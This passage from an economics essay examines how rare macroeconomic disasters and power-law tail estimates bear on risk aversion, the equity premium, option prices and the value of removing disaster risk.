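| As in Barro's list | 4.3 | 2.2% |
| All 50% | 3.3 | 1.0% |

A few entries on the list therefore strongly influence γ. At γ = 4, the ten falls of at least 45 percent supply about 85 percent of the disaster part of the premium. Changing just one entry, from Barro's uncertain 64 percent for Germany in 1944–46 to the 41 percent that Barro and Ursúa found for German consumption, lowers the premium in the 2007 model from 5.9 to 4.9 percent. Using their 74 percent for German GDP instead raises it to 9.4 percent.

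The result also depends on how economists measure the falls. When Barro measured the same 60 disasters against trend growth, the premium at γ = 4 in his 2006 model rose from 3.6 to 6.4 percent. Much of the increase disappeared when he also let disasters last three to five years, but a choice about measurement can change the result as much as a large change in γ.

An estimate of γ should therefore be used only with the disasters it was estimated from. With Barro's γ of 4, the model would overshoot the premium on Barro and Ursúa's disasters, where 3.5 is enough to match it. With γ = 3.5, it would fall far short on Nakamura and colleagues' partly temporary disasters, which require 6.4. Two pairs of γ and p that give the same premium can also imply very different willingness to pay to remove disasters.

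Average returns are even less informative about θ. Once γ is known, they identify only the effective rate at which people discount the future, which is 2.7 percent a year in Barro's calibration. Many combinations of impatience and θ would give that rate, so Barro had to take his elasticity from Gruber.

### Estimates of γ from other behaviour

If γ measures something general about people, it should also show up outside the stock market. There are many estimates of it, although Barro and Jin write that good ones "do not exist". In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate risk aversion from intertemporal substitution. They find that publication bias makes reported values too high on average. After correcting for it, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also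 find that economists tend to assume higher values in their models than they estimate from data. The finance range includes both Barro's γ and Nakamura and colleagues', but it is too wide to help us choose between them.

Experiments often give lower values. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026), in *Bounding risk aversion*, reanalysed a large experiment in which people divided a budget between assets that pay out in different circumstances. Their method finds the narrowest range of γ that could explain each person's choices, without assuming that γ is the same at every level of income. For most people this range is narrow, so a constant γ describes their choices fairly well. For many, the whole range is below 2. But participants were dividing an experimental budget, and they may feel differently about losing half of their consumption.

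The most serious challenge comes from *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty 2006), which infers γ from how much people work. Suppose someone's wage rises by 1 percent. An hour of work now buys 1 percent more, but the worker is also 1 percent richer, so each unit of consumption is worth γ percent less to them. The reward for an extra hour therefore changes by about 1 − γ percent. At γ = 4 it falls by 3 percent, so people should work much less when their pay goes up, but studies of labour supply do not find this.

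Income from other sources weakens the effect, because a 1 percent wage rise then increases total income by less than 1 percent. In the United States, capital income is about half as large as labour income. Chetty calculates that γ can be at most 1.5 there if higher wages do not reduce hours. The decline in working hours over the past century suggests that higher wages do reduce hours somewhat, which raises the limit to about 2. Across 33 sets of estimates, he finds a mean γ of 0.71 and a range of 0.15 to 1.78.

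People might also keep working as their pay rises because consumption is more valuable to them when they work, for example because they need transport and work clothes. Chetty estimates the strength of this effect from how consumption changes when people lose a job, become disabled or retire. He concludes that giving up work would reduce a well-insured person's consumption by less than 15 percent. Allowing for an effect of that size raises the mean γ to 0.97.

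Barro replies that labour supply does not restrict γ under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences. He adds leisure to the model by replacing consumption C with C · (1 − L)^λ, where L is the share of time spent working. The parameter λ determines how people trade consumption against leisure, so he can choose λ to match any response of hours to wages and still choose γ to match the equity premium.

Barro is right that labour supply alone does not rule out a high γ, but his reply does not explain why consumption falls so little when people stop working. Chetty had already noted that his bound also applies to a wider class of preferences that includes Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, as long as the person learns the outcome of the gamble immediately. Barro's version can combine a high γ with realistic working hours, but only by making consumption much more valuable to people who work. If people work a third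 of their available time, labour receives two-thirds of output and γ = 4, a fully insured person who stopped work permanently would choose to consume a third less, which is more than twice Chetty's limit.

Chetty accepts that people often behave as if γ were high, and concludes that something other than falling marginal utility must make them cautious. Chetty (2004), in *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, offers one possible explanation, which is that some goods, such as a house, are costly to give up. After a moderate loss of income, a family may keep the house and cut everything else sharply, while after a large loss it would move and spread the cuts more evenly. People would then be more averse to moderate losses than to large ones, so an estimate of γ based on their caution about moderate losses would be too high for a disaster.

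Willingness to pay depends on how much more valuable consumption becomes when it halves, and a γ of 4 could describe how investors price shares without describing that. If γ is no higher than 2, Barro's 60 disasters produce a premium of only about 1.1 percent. To reach 4.3 percent, p would have to be about 7 percent, or a disaster every 14 years in the average country. Anyone who accepts Chetty's bound therefore needs another explanation for most of the premium.

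## The largest disasters and the shape of the tail

The deepest falls account for most of the disaster premium, so an estimate of γ depends on how common such falls are and how much deeper a fall could be. The list of past disasters is a poor guide to both because it probably lacks some of the worst cases. Averaging over it also gives zero probability to any fall larger than the worst one recorded, as Barro and Jin point out in a 2009 draft of their paper. They fitted a curve to the disaster sizes, which gives an estimate of the chance of larger falls.

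### Fitting a power law

The curve describes z = 1/(1 − b), the ratio of normal consumption to consumption in the disaster. A fall of 50 percent makes z equal to 2, and a fall of 90 percent makes it 10. The premium formula contains this ratio, because (1 − b)^(−γ) equals z^γ.

Under a power law, the chance that a disaster is at least as large as z is

(z0/z)^α

Here z0 is the smallest disaster counted, 1.105, which corresponds to a fall of 9.5 percent. The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Doubling z makes a disaster 16 times rarer if α is 4 and 64 times rarer if α is 6, so a lower α means more very large disasters.

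Barro and Jin first fitted one power law to all the disasters, choosing the α that makes the observed sizes most likely. The estimated α was 6.27 for consumption and 6.86 for GDP. γ then has to be 3.97 for consumption or 4.33 for GDP to produce a 5 percent premium on company assets.

But this curve underestimates the number of large disasters. With α at 6.27, we would expect seven or eight of the 99 consumption disasters to be falls of at least 40 percent. Barro and Ursúa's slightly shorter list from 2008 has 11 such falls. Mild disasters largely determine the fit because they outnumber severe ones, but they hardly affect the premium.

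Barro and Jin therefore switched to a double power law, which has one exponent, β, below a cutoff and another, α, above it. They estimated both exponents and the cutoff from the data. The table gives their results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Consumption | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Single law: α | 6.27 (4.96 to 8.12) | 6.86 (5.56 to 8.48) |
| Single law: γ | 3.97 (3.13 to 5.13) | 4.33 (3.50 to 5.33) |
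| Double law: β, below the cutoff | 10.10 (7.37 to 15.17) | 10.51 (8.67 to 20.98) |
| Double law: cutoff for z | 1.38 (a 27.5% fall) | 1.47 (a 32% fall) |
| Disasters above the cutoff | 22 of 99 | 21 of 157 |
| Double law: α, above the cutoff | 4.16 (2.66 to 6.14) | 3.53 (2.39 to 6.07) |
| Double law: γ | 3.00 (2.16 to 4.15) | 2.75 (2.04 to 4.21) |

The double law fits the large disasters much better. For consumption, it implies about ten falls of at least 40 percent. When large disasters are more common, people demand the same premium with less risk aversion, so the estimate of γ drops to about 3, with an interval of roughly 2 to 4.

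This is lower than the 3.5 that Barro and Ursúa needed with the raw list. Barro and Jin attribute the gap to missing disasters. Leaving out a few extreme disasters barely changes the fitted exponent but greatly lowers an average over the list. Later data suggest that the list was incomplete. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa, 2011) added Russia, where consumption fell by 71 percent during World War I, the revolution and the civil war, and by 58 percent in World War II. It also added China, where GDP halved between 1936 and 1946.

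### How firm the estimates are

The estimate of γ does not change much with the other inputs. For consumption, Barro and Jin find that raising or lowering p by one percentage point from 3.8 percent changes γ by only 0.2. If the target premium were 3 percent instead of 5, γ would be 2.6, and at 7 percent it would be 3.2.

They also raised the threshold from 9.5 to 14.5 percent. For consumption, α barely changed, from 4.16 to 4.05, and γ stayed at 3.00. They describe the GDP results as analogous, but α rose from 3.53 to 4.77 and γ from 2.75 to 3.41, because the estimated cutoff moved from a 32 percent decline to a 17 percent decline. The shape of the GDP tail is therefore less certain than that of the consumption tail.

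The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the method treats disasters that share a cause, such as World War II, as independent draws.

Brzeziński (2013), in *Relative risk aversion and power-law distribution of macroeconomic disasters*, repeated the analysis with a more refined fitting method and a more comprehensive data set, and reported that Barro and Jin's results replicate. The *Journal of Applied Econometrics* published the replication in 2015. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one fitting method. But the sample of very large disasters is still small, because any such data set has to draw on largely the same wars and depressions.

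### The race between α and γ

Both the premium and willingness to pay (WTP) depend on averages of z raised to some power k. Under a single power law, the density of z is α · z0^α · z^(−α−1). Multiplying by z^k and integrating from z0 upwards gives

E(z^k) = α · z0^k / (α − k)

The average is finite only if α is greater than k. Each doubling of z makes disasters 2^α times rarer but gives each one 2^k times the weight. If k is at least α, the weight grows at least as fast as the probability falls, and the average is infinite. In the double law, the same condition applies to the α above the cutoff.

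The premium depends on the value of an extra unit of consumption after a disaster, which is z^γ times its normal value. It is therefore finite only if α is greater than γ (the case k = γ). WTP depends on well-being itself, which involves consumption to the power 1 − γ, so the relevant average is E(1 − b)^(1−γ), or E(z^(γ−1)). This average is finite if α is greater than γ − 1. If γ is between α and α + 1, the premium is infinite but this average is finite.

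In Barro and Jin's model, the equity premium rises with risk aversion, γ, and falls with the tail exponent, α. It increases sharply as γ approaches α. The table uses their double power law for consumption disasters.

| γ | Equity premium on company assets |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 5.0% |
| 3.5 | 12% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 4.16 or more | Infinite |

On Barro and Ursúa's raw list, a γ of 3.5 gives a premium of only 4.9 percent. The 12 percent premium here comes mostly from adding disasters larger than any on that list. With this tail, Nakamura and colleagues' γ of 6.4 would make even the average used to calculate WTP infinite, because γ − 1 is 5.4, which exceeds the tail exponent of 4.16.

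### Falls deeper than those on the list

We can calculate how much of these averages comes from disasters larger than some size z1. Among disasters above the cutoff, their share of E(z^k) is

(z1/cutoff)^(−(α−k))

The worst fall in Barro's 2006 data is 64 percent, which makes z1 equal to 2.78. For consumption, that is 2.01 times the cutoff of 1.38. With α at 4.16 and γ at 3, falls larger than 64 percent account for 2.01^(−1.16), or 44 percent, of E(z^γ). The table also gives the result for GDP.

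| Share due to falls of more than 64% | Consumption (α = 4.16, γ = 3.00) | GDP (α = 3.53, γ = 2.75) |
|---|---|---|
| E(z^γ), for the premium | 44% | 61% |
| E(z^(γ−1)), for WTP | 22% | 32% |

The later figures for Russia and Germany include falls deeper than 64 percent, but moving z1 out to those cases does not remove the problem. Falls deeper than Russia's 71 percent still account for 35 percent of E(z^γ) in the consumption column, and falls deeper than the 74 percent fall in German GDP account for 47 percent in the GDP column.

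The consumption curve implies that a country suffers a fall in consumption of more than 64 percent about once in 2,200 years. These falls account for only about 4 percent of the average loss from disasters of every size, but about 58 percent of the disaster part of the premium. The curve implies a fall of more than 90 percent only about once in 450,000 years, yet leaving out falls that large would lower the premium from 5.0 to 4.3 percent.

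WTP depends less directly on these extreme cases because its average uses a lower power of z. But the γ in that average is chosen to match the premium, so an error in the far tail still affects WTP through γ.

The shape of the curve that far into the tail is an assumption. Pueyo (2013), in *Is it a power law distribution?*, examined 691 contractions in GDP per person in 39 countries and found a power law in b rather than in z. The density is proportional to b^(−1.77) for losses from about 5.5 percent to 50 percent. For contractions of 5 to 32 percent, the data are more than a thousand times as likely under this law as under Barro and Jin's form.

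This is less damaging to Barro and Jin than it sounds, because much of the range lies below their threshold, and they don't need the milder disasters to follow a power law. For losses above 32 percent, the evidence favours Pueyo's law by only two to one. For the seven losses above 50 percent, the two forms fit about equally well, and Pueyo considers Barro and Jin's more plausible there because his law has to bend downwards before losses reach 100 percent.

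The way the tail bends could greatly affect the premium. If the density of b stayed above zero all the way to a total loss, the chance of exceeding a given z would eventually fall only in proportion to 1/z. That is a tail exponent of 1, which would make the premium infinite for any γ of 1 or more. Seven contractions are too few to rule this out, so the case for a thinner tail relies partly on assuming that the premium is finite.

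### When the premium appears to be infinite

Barro and Jin make that assumption openly. They take it as known that the premium is around 3 to 7 percent, and for each possible α they choose the γ that reproduces 5 percent. Their estimates always satisfy the condition that α is greater than γ because of this method, so that result is not a finding about disasters.

They then consider a "super disaster" from a separate distribution with a much lower exponent, and a probability of perhaps 0.01 percent a year. There would be a 61 percent chance of seeing none in 5,000 country-years, which is more than their data contain. Yet γ would have to be below this lower exponent for the premium to be finite, however rare super disasters were. If the exponent could be anything, γ could be close to zero. The original puzzle was that γ had to be absurdly high, and here it becomes absurdly low. (Martin Weitzman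 had reached a similar result by assuming that people don't know how variable ordinary shocks are.)

Any upper limit on b below 100 percent would make the premium finite. But if there is any chance of losing everything, the formula gives an infinite premium for every positive γ. Barro and Jin answer that the formula assumes a safe asset that pays out in every disaster, and no asset can pay out after the end of the world. The largest survivable disasters may add little to the premium if bills lose nearly as much as shares. In the 25 wartime consumption disasters with data, the median return on bills after inflation was −6.2 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent in 33 peacetime ones.

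This is a reasonable defence of a finite premium, but it doesn't carry over to WTP. If bills collapse along with shares in the largest disasters, the premium would contain little information about those disasters. WTP would still depend on them, because a 95 percent loss of consumption is just as bad for people when bills collapse too.

### Does a thin tail rule out existential risk?

The economist Robin Hanson concluded from the 2009 draft that downturns are not existential risks, in a post of that title on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that epidemics, wars and earthquakes have long tails, so most of the expected harm comes from the largest possible events, which could plausibly threaten humanity's existence. Most people who can expect to die in an epidemic, for example, will die in one that kills much of the population. For economic downturns, however, the draft estimated α at about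 5, with an interval of 3.5 to 7, which is too high for a long tail. Hanson notes that a long tail requires an α of 2 or less.

These numbers use a different scale from the ones above. The density is z^(−α) in the draft and z^(−(α+1)) in the published paper, so the draft's 5 corresponds to 4 in the published paper, and Hanson's limit of 2 corresponds to 1. At or below that limit, the average of z itself is infinite. The published estimates of 4.16 and 3.53 and the lower ends of their intervals are all well above it.

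Hanson is right on this measure, because falls of more than 64 percent account for only a small part of the average loss. But his test values every unit of lost consumption equally. If we weight losses by how much people need the consumption, the limit rises from 1 to γ for the premium and γ − 1 for WTP, and the same tail is no longer thin by a comfortable margin.

The estimated chance of an extreme collapse is also very sensitive to α. With α at 4.16, the chance that a country loses 99 percent of its consumption is about one in 6 billion a year. With α at 2.66, the bottom of the confidence interval, and everything else unchanged, it is about one in 10 million, more than 600 times as high. Both estimates come from extending a curve far beyond the deepest falls in the data.

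A reader who replied to Hanson suggested that downturns that start within the economy may be unlikely to destroy it, but that shocks from outside might. The historical data provide partial evidence on this point because they include the economic effects of two world wars. But they measure consumption per person, which leaves out deaths. A war or epidemic could kill a large part of the population and reduce the survivors' consumption by much less.

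Hanson's argument is therefore strongest as a limit on extrapolating from past collapses. If future collapses have the same causes as those since 1870, in a similar mix, declines of much more than 70 or 80 percent should be very rare. The exponent is not evidence about a new cause, such as AI, because a new cause can have its own probability and tail.

Suppose a new cause produces a disaster in only 0.01 percent of years, but with a tail exponent of 1. Its disasters would be 380 times rarer than ordinary ones, but it would be about five times as likely as all the historical causes together to cut a country's consumption by more than 90 percent.

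## Whether asset prices really measure disaster risk

Every estimate of γ so far assumes that shareholders earn the equity premium for bearing disaster risk. If they earn part of it for some other reason, a model that attributes all of it to disasters gives the wrong γ. The assumption has some direct support. *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, by Huang, Jin and Zhou, cites a 2016 survey of Americans in which 45 percent said that concern about economic disasters was a very or extremely important factor in how much they invest in shares. But the survey does not measure how much of the premium comes from this concern.

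### Disaster risk that changes over time

If the disaster probability p is constant, shares always sell for the same multiple of current consumption. In years without a disaster, their price should therefore be about as volatile as consumption, whose growth has an annual standard deviation of 2 percent in Barro's calibration. Actual share prices are far more volatile. The S&P 500 fell by 20.5 percent on a single day in October 1987, and no disaster followed. Barro's model can match the average return on shares, but not their volatility.

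Gabaix (2012), in *Variable Rare Disasters*, and Wachter (2013), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, address this by letting disaster risk change over time. Wachter varies the probability of a disaster, p, while Gabaix mainly varies how much each asset would lose in one.

The effect can be strong in Barro's own pricing formula. With his disasters, γ at 4 and an intertemporal elasticity of 2, each percentage point added permanently to p raises the dividend-price ratio by about half a point. If the ratio starts at 5 percent, a permanent rise in p from 1.7 to 3.7 percent raises it to about 6 percent and lowers share prices by about 17 percent, although nobody's consumption has changed. Prices fall by less if people expect the danger to pass.

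Disaster risk that varies over time can also lower the γ needed to match the premium. Shares then lose value when the danger increases, as well as in disasters. Under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences with γ above θ, people dislike news of greater danger even before it affects their consumption, so they demand extra return on assets that fall on such news. Wachter uses a γ of 3, with p averaging about 3.6 percent. Gabaix keeps the older utility function, under which this extra return does not arise, and uses a γ of 4.

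Economists have often inferred the changes in p from asset prices. If they choose p each year to fit share prices, the fit is not evidence that disaster risk moves those prices. Huang and colleagues call this a circularity problem. They estimate the changes from consumption data alone, using records from 42 countries that go back as far as 1833.

In their model, the world and each country have an index of danger that usually drifts back to a normal level but sometimes jumps. A world disaster can raise a country's index, and so can the country's own disaster in the year before. The estimated probability that a world disaster was under way is above 50 percent for 1914–16, 1931 and 1940–44, but the recession of 2007–09 does not register as one.

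Huang and colleagues need a γ of 5.2 to match average returns, which is above Barro's 3 to 4 but below the 6.4 of Nakamura and colleagues, whose model they extend. Letting disaster risk change over time may not explain the whole drop from 6.4, because Huang and colleagues also assume that recovery starts only once a disaster ends and allow the shocks in successive disaster years to be related.

### Crash insurance

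Option prices provide evidence on crashes that have not happened. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. A put on a share index with a strike 30 percent below today's level pays out only if the market falls by more than 30 percent. Its price is therefore what investors will pay for insurance against a fall that large.

Economists can't read the chance of a crash directly from that price, because a payout is worth more in a disaster. Suppose there is a 1.7 percent chance of a disaster in which consumption falls by 40 percent. At γ = 4, an extra unit of consumption would be worth 7.7 times as much after the fall. Someone who cared only about the average payout would pay the same price if they believed the chance was 12 percent. Economists call the 12 percent a risk-neutral probability. To recover the 1.7 percent, they need either a value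 for γ or separate evidence on how often the market falls.

Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011), in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options*, take risk-neutral probabilities from S&P 500 options with different strikes and actual probabilities from the history of share returns. They translate returns into consumption growth by assuming that the logarithms of the two move in a fixed proportion. For comparison, they calibrate a second model to disasters like those in Barro's data. Both models match the average growth and variability of American consumption.

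| | Model based on historical disasters | Model based on option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in consumption | One a century, averaging −26% | 1.4 a year, averaging −0.6% |
| Chance per year of a fall of about 8% or more | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| Chance per year of a fall of about 14% or more | 0.79% | 0.02% |
| γ | 5.4 | 10.1 |

The two models imply similar frequencies for moderate falls. But a fall of 14 percent, close to Barro's threshold for a disaster, happens about once in 130 years in the first model and once in 5,000 years in the second. Because large disasters are so rare in the second model, its γ has to be about 10 to produce the premium.

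The disaster model also can't explain everything in option prices. Any such model limits the average log return that an investment can earn over bills. The limit is 0.045 a year in the model with historical disasters, just above the premium of 0.044 that Backus and colleagues want to match. In the option model it is 0.76. Backus and colleagues concluded in a 2009 draft that investors seem to demand a large premium for whatever risk there is in selling options. If part of that risk is unrelated to consumption, option prices are a poor guide to consumption disasters.

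The comparison is also weak because the plotted options have strikes within about 6 percent of the current index, so their prices provide little evidence about a 40 percent crash. The model also holds the risk of disaster constant, whereas in Wachter's model changes in that risk make share prices volatile.

Barro and Liao (2020), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, therefore use puts with strikes 10 to 50 percent below the current index, and combine them with a power law for disaster sizes. A disaster of size z divides the share price by z. A put whose strike is a fraction ε of the current price then pays ε − 1/z, provided that z is greater than 1/ε. Barro and Liao weight this payout by z^γ, the value of an extra unit of consumption in the disaster, and average it over the power law. For an option that expires in T years, the price as a fraction of the share price is

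p · T · α · z0^α · ε^(1+α−γ) / [(α − γ)(1 + α − γ)]

The formula leaves out the chance of two disasters before the option expires, so Barro and Liao apply it only to options with maturities of up to six months.

According to the formula, doubling the time to expiry should double the price, because it doubles the chance of a disaster. Ordinary fluctuations would make the price grow only with the square root of time. In data on seven share indices, including American prices from 1994 to 2018, the estimated exponent on time is 0.50 for puts with strikes at the current price and 0.96 for these puts. This is good evidence that investors buy these puts as insurance against sudden crashes.

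The estimated exponent on the strike is 4.55, so α − γ is about 3.55. Option prices reveal only this difference, not α or γ separately. Barro and Liao assume that γ is 3, which puts α at about 6.5, close to the 6.27 that Barro and Jin found with a single power law for consumption disasters.

The average p also depends on the assumed γ. At γ = 3 it is 6.1 percent a year, well above the 3 to 4 percent from counting disasters. If we hold the fitted option prices fixed and change γ in the formula, p becomes 3.9 percent at γ = 5 and 3.1 percent at γ = 6. A γ of 5 would bring the estimate from options into line with the historical count, but α would then have to be about 8.5, just outside the 95 percent interval for consumption disasters.

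The double power law fits much less well. Its α of 4.16 for the largest disasters and γ of 3.00 imply an exponent on the strike of only 2.16. Halving the strike would then divide a put's price by about 4, whereas the estimated exponent of 4.55 divides it by about 23, leaving aside the part of the price that comes from changing risk. Insurance against the deepest crashes is therefore far cheaper than the double law predicts, which supports Backus and colleagues' finding that option prices imply milder disasters than the historical record. However, this insurance would also be cheap if buyers doubted that sellers could pay in such a crash, as they may.

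### Probability or fear?

Barro and Liao find that p varies sharply from month to month. Their estimate for the United States reaches 29 percent a year in August 1998, during the Russian financial crisis, and 42 percent in late 2008. In October 1987 it reaches 135 percent, which is possible because it is a yearly rate, equivalent to roughly an 11 percent chance of disaster within a month.

A rise in p lowers share prices, so a put can pay out even if no disaster follows. Barro and Liao add a second term to their formula to account for this. Even when p is zero, the term makes a put with a 90 percent strike as expensive as if p were about 4 percent. Models that leave it out therefore overestimate p. Seo and Wachter made this point in 2016 and, according to Barro and Liao, reconciled option prices with the historical disasters by letting p vary.

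These estimates are still hard to read as the actual chance of a disaster. The average estimate for the United States is 0.4 percent from 1983 until just before the 1987 crash, 2.9 percent from late 1988 to mid-1994, and 7.0 percent from then until 2018. Some of the increase may come from a change of data source in 1994, but the real danger is unlikely to have grown seventeenfold. Because Barro and Liao hold γ and α constant, any change in how fearful investors are appears as a change in p. Their estimates probably track fear better than they measure how often disasters occur.

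### How frequent would disasters have to be?

In *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Julliard and Ghosh (2012) used yearly data and allowed bad years to be more likely than they had been in the sample. They looked for the smallest change in the probabilities that would reconcile returns with the standard model. Even with that change, risk aversion (γ) had to be very high to explain the premium.

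They also took probabilities that would justify the premium at a low γ and asked what history those probabilities would produce. Bad years would be so common that the record would usually include some, and the premium would no longer look puzzling. A history like ours would be very unlikely. The same probabilities also made the model worse at explaining why some groups of shares earn more than others.

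Much of the disagreement with Barro comes from how long a disaster lasts. If consumption falls by 42 percent in a single jump and risk aversion γ is 4, an extra unit of consumption becomes 8.8 times as valuable, and a yearly disaster probability p of 1.7 percent produces a disaster premium of about 5.6 percent. If the same fall is split into four yearly falls of 12.7 percent, each priced separately, an extra unit becomes only 1.7 times as valuable each year as the year before. The premium drops to about 0.6 percent, and p would have to be about 15 percent, or one disaster every six or seven years, to bring it back to 5.6 percent.

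This calculation overstates the problem with Barro's model because it treats each bad year as a surprise unrelated to the next. People who see a war begin expect several bad years. Under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, those expectations make shares riskier from the first year, when their price falls. That is why spreading permanent disasters over several years raised γ only from 3.0 to 4.4 in Nakamura and colleagues' model. Julliard and Ghosh's result is therefore a strong objection to models that combine disasters with the older utility function, but a weaker one to the later models, which already have a higher γ.

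### Long-run growth risk

The main rival explanation is long-run risk, a theory without disasters that Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed in 2004. In their model, expected growth drifts up and down, and small changes in it last for many years. If expected growth drops by half a percentage point and a tenth of the shortfall disappears each year, consumption eventually ends up about 5 percent lower than it would have been. Share prices fall as soon as people learn of the drop.

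Bansal and Yaron also let the variability of growth change over time. Because the shocks are mild, people have to be very risk-averse to demand a large premium for bearing them. Barro and Jin (2021) point out in *Rare events and long-run risks* that this explanation needs a γ of about 10, even with an elasticity of 1.5 and dividends that respond strongly to consumption.

Both explanations can be partly true. Barro and Jin estimate a model that includes both, using 4,814 annual observations of consumption from 42 countries between 1851 and 2012. In the model, each year's growth in potential consumption has a constant part, a slowly changing part and an ordinary shock, plus a permanent shock if the country is in a disaster. The model can separate the two risks because disasters are sudden and large while long-run growth changes smoothly. It classifies the world wars and the Great Depression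 as disasters, but treats Japan's boom from 1945 to 1972 as high long-run growth and the American recession of 2007–09 as low long-run growth.

Barro and Jin find that most of the equity premium comes from disasters, with a moderate contribution from long-run risk. To match the premium, they need a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of about 6. That is only slightly below Nakamura and colleagues' estimate of 6.4, which Barro and Jin had suggested might be unrealistically high.

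Long-run risk helps the model fit the Sharpe ratio, which is the equity premium divided by the standard deviation of the return. A model with too little volatility makes this ratio too high. Barro and Jin still find it hard to match the premium and the Sharpe ratio together, so even the combined model does not fully explain how share prices behave.

### What forecasters believe and what investors pay for

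Another way to avoid circularity is to ask people how likely they think a bad outcome is. Naebi (2026) takes the probabilities of very low GDP growth that economists give in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey. She uses them as investors' beliefs about disaster risk in the models of Barro, Gourio and Gabaix. The equity premium that results rises in crises but averages only about 3.3 percent, roughly half the historical American figure.

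Naebi describes this as a conservative upper bound and concludes that disaster models leave out something important. That may be right, but raising γ by less than 1 doubles the premium in Barro's 2007 calibration. The shortfall therefore suggests that disasters alone don't explain the premium at the usual values of γ, but it doesn't rule out a slightly higher γ. This result also depends on investors sharing the forecasters' beliefs.

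*Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles*, by Gerrit Meyerheim, keeps the historical probability of disaster but changes how investors respond to it. According to 190researchblog's *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8 (Even If History Says 1‑in‑60)*, the model uses a disaster probability of about 1.7 percent, and disasters cut consumption by 29 percent. Investors have ordinary risk aversion but also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which Meyerheim calls tail aversion. Share prices fall more than consumption in a disaster, by about 44 percent.

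Meyerheim chooses the parameters to match an average return of 7.1 percent on shares and 1.3 percent on riskless assets. Investors then price assets as if the chance of a disaster were about 13 percent a year, although they don't believe it is. Most of the gap between 1.7 and 13 percent arises because they value a payout much more in a disaster.

If ordinary risk aversion alone explained the whole gap for a 29 percent fall, γ would be about 6.3. In Meyerheim's calibration, tail aversion is of roughly the same order as ordinary risk aversion. If the two contributed equally, γ would be only about 3. This split would be hard to confirm from the data, because distinguishing the model from one without tail aversion could take about 40 years of annual data, according to 190researchblog.

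### The range of γ for welfare questions

These explanations imply very different values for consumption in a disaster. The table shows how much more an extra unit of consumption would be worth after a 40 percent fall.

| Explanation of the premium | γ | Value of an extra unit after a 40% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, permanent disasters | 3 to 4 | 5 to 8 times as much |
| Changing risk, Wachter | 3 | 5 times |
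| Changing risk, Huang and colleagues | 5.2 | 14 times |
| Disasters and long-run risk, Barro and Jin | About 6 | 21 times |
| Long, partly reversed disasters | 6.4 | 26 times |
| Long-run risk alone | About 10 | 165 times |

A range of about 3 to 6.5 for γ is reasonable for anyone who thinks disasters explain most of the premium. The lower end does not require disasters to explain all of it, because even a large error about the source of the premium changes γ fairly little. If disasters account for only half of Barro's 4.3 percent premium on company assets, γ falls from about 3.6 to about 2.8 with his disasters.

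Long-run risk models get a γ of 10 by fitting small changes in growth, and Backus and colleagues' similar figure comes from frequent jumps averaging less than 1 percent. A γ of 10 implies that people would value an extra unit of consumption 165 times as much after losing 40 percent of their consumption, but neither estimate is based on losses that large. If either explanation is correct, the premium contains little information about how much people fear a large disaster, and welfare calculations need a γ from another source.

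Tail aversion also raises an ethical question. If people care more about the worst outcomes, a government that respects their preferences should count that extra concern and use an effective γ of about 6. If people instead overweight those outcomes because they doubt their own estimates of the risk, a government that trusted the 1.7 percent would have no reason to do the same and should use about 3. Asset prices could be identical in the two cases.

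Barro and Liao estimated an average disaster probability p of 6.1 percent from option prices by assuming a risk aversion γ of 3. If γ were 6, the same prices would imply a p only about half as high, so using 6.1 percent with a γ of 6 would overstate the value of removing the risk.

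## What a society would pay to remove disaster risk

Robert Lucas argued in 1987, and again in 2003, that people would gain almost nothing if a government removed every ordinary fluctuation in their consumption. Suppose, for example, that consumption varies around its trend with a standard deviation, σ, of 2 percent, and each year's deviation disappears by the next year. If people have constant relative risk aversion γ, their willingness to pay (WTP) to remove these fluctuations, as a share of consumption, is about ½γσ². At γ = 4, this is 0.5 × 4 × 0.02² = 0.0008, or 0.08 percent.

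Barro replies that Lucas's model can't explain the high equity premium or the low return on bills. If a model fails to account for most of what investors demand for bearing risk, its estimate of the cost of risk is probably wrong too. He therefore adopts the principle, which he credits to Andrew Atkeson and Christopher Phelan, that economists should measure the cost of uncertainty in a model that at least roughly reproduces how asset markets price it. Such a model will overstate the cost if shareholders earn much of the premium for reasons other than bearing risk.

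### From share prices to willingness to pay

Barro's calculation uses the price-dividend ratio, V, which is the price of a claim on all consumption from now on, divided by current consumption. Under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, V is directly related to well-being, U:

1. If consumption rose by 1 percent at every date, U would rise by 1 percent. The extra consumption would be worth 1 percent of the claim's price, which is V · C. So U equals V · C times the value of an extra unit of current consumption.
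2. The value of that extra unit is (1 − β) · (U/C)^θ, where β is the weight on the future.
3. Combining the two gives U = C · [(1 − β) · V]^(1/(1−θ)).

Let V* be the price-dividend ratio without the risk. People are indifferent when consuming C with the risk is as good as consuming (1 − w) · C without it, so

WTP = 1 − (V/V*)^(1/(1−θ))

Barro sets the intertemporal elasticity of substitution at 2, so θ is 0.5 and the exponent is 2. If removing a risk raises V by 1 percent, people would give up about 2 percent of their consumption to remove it.

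Nobody can observe V*, because no shares trade in an economy without disasters. The model has to supply it:

1/V = ρ − (1−θ)·g* + (1−θ)·½γσ² + (1−θ)·p·[E(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1 − (γ−1)·E(b)]/(γ−1)

Here ρ is the rate of impatience, 5.2 percent a year, and g* is expected growth, which is 2.0 percent after allowing for disasters. With Barro's disasters and γ at 4, V is 20.7, so 1/V is 0.0483. The last term, for disasters, is

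0.5 × 0.017 × (4.05 − 1 − 0.87)/3 = 0.0062

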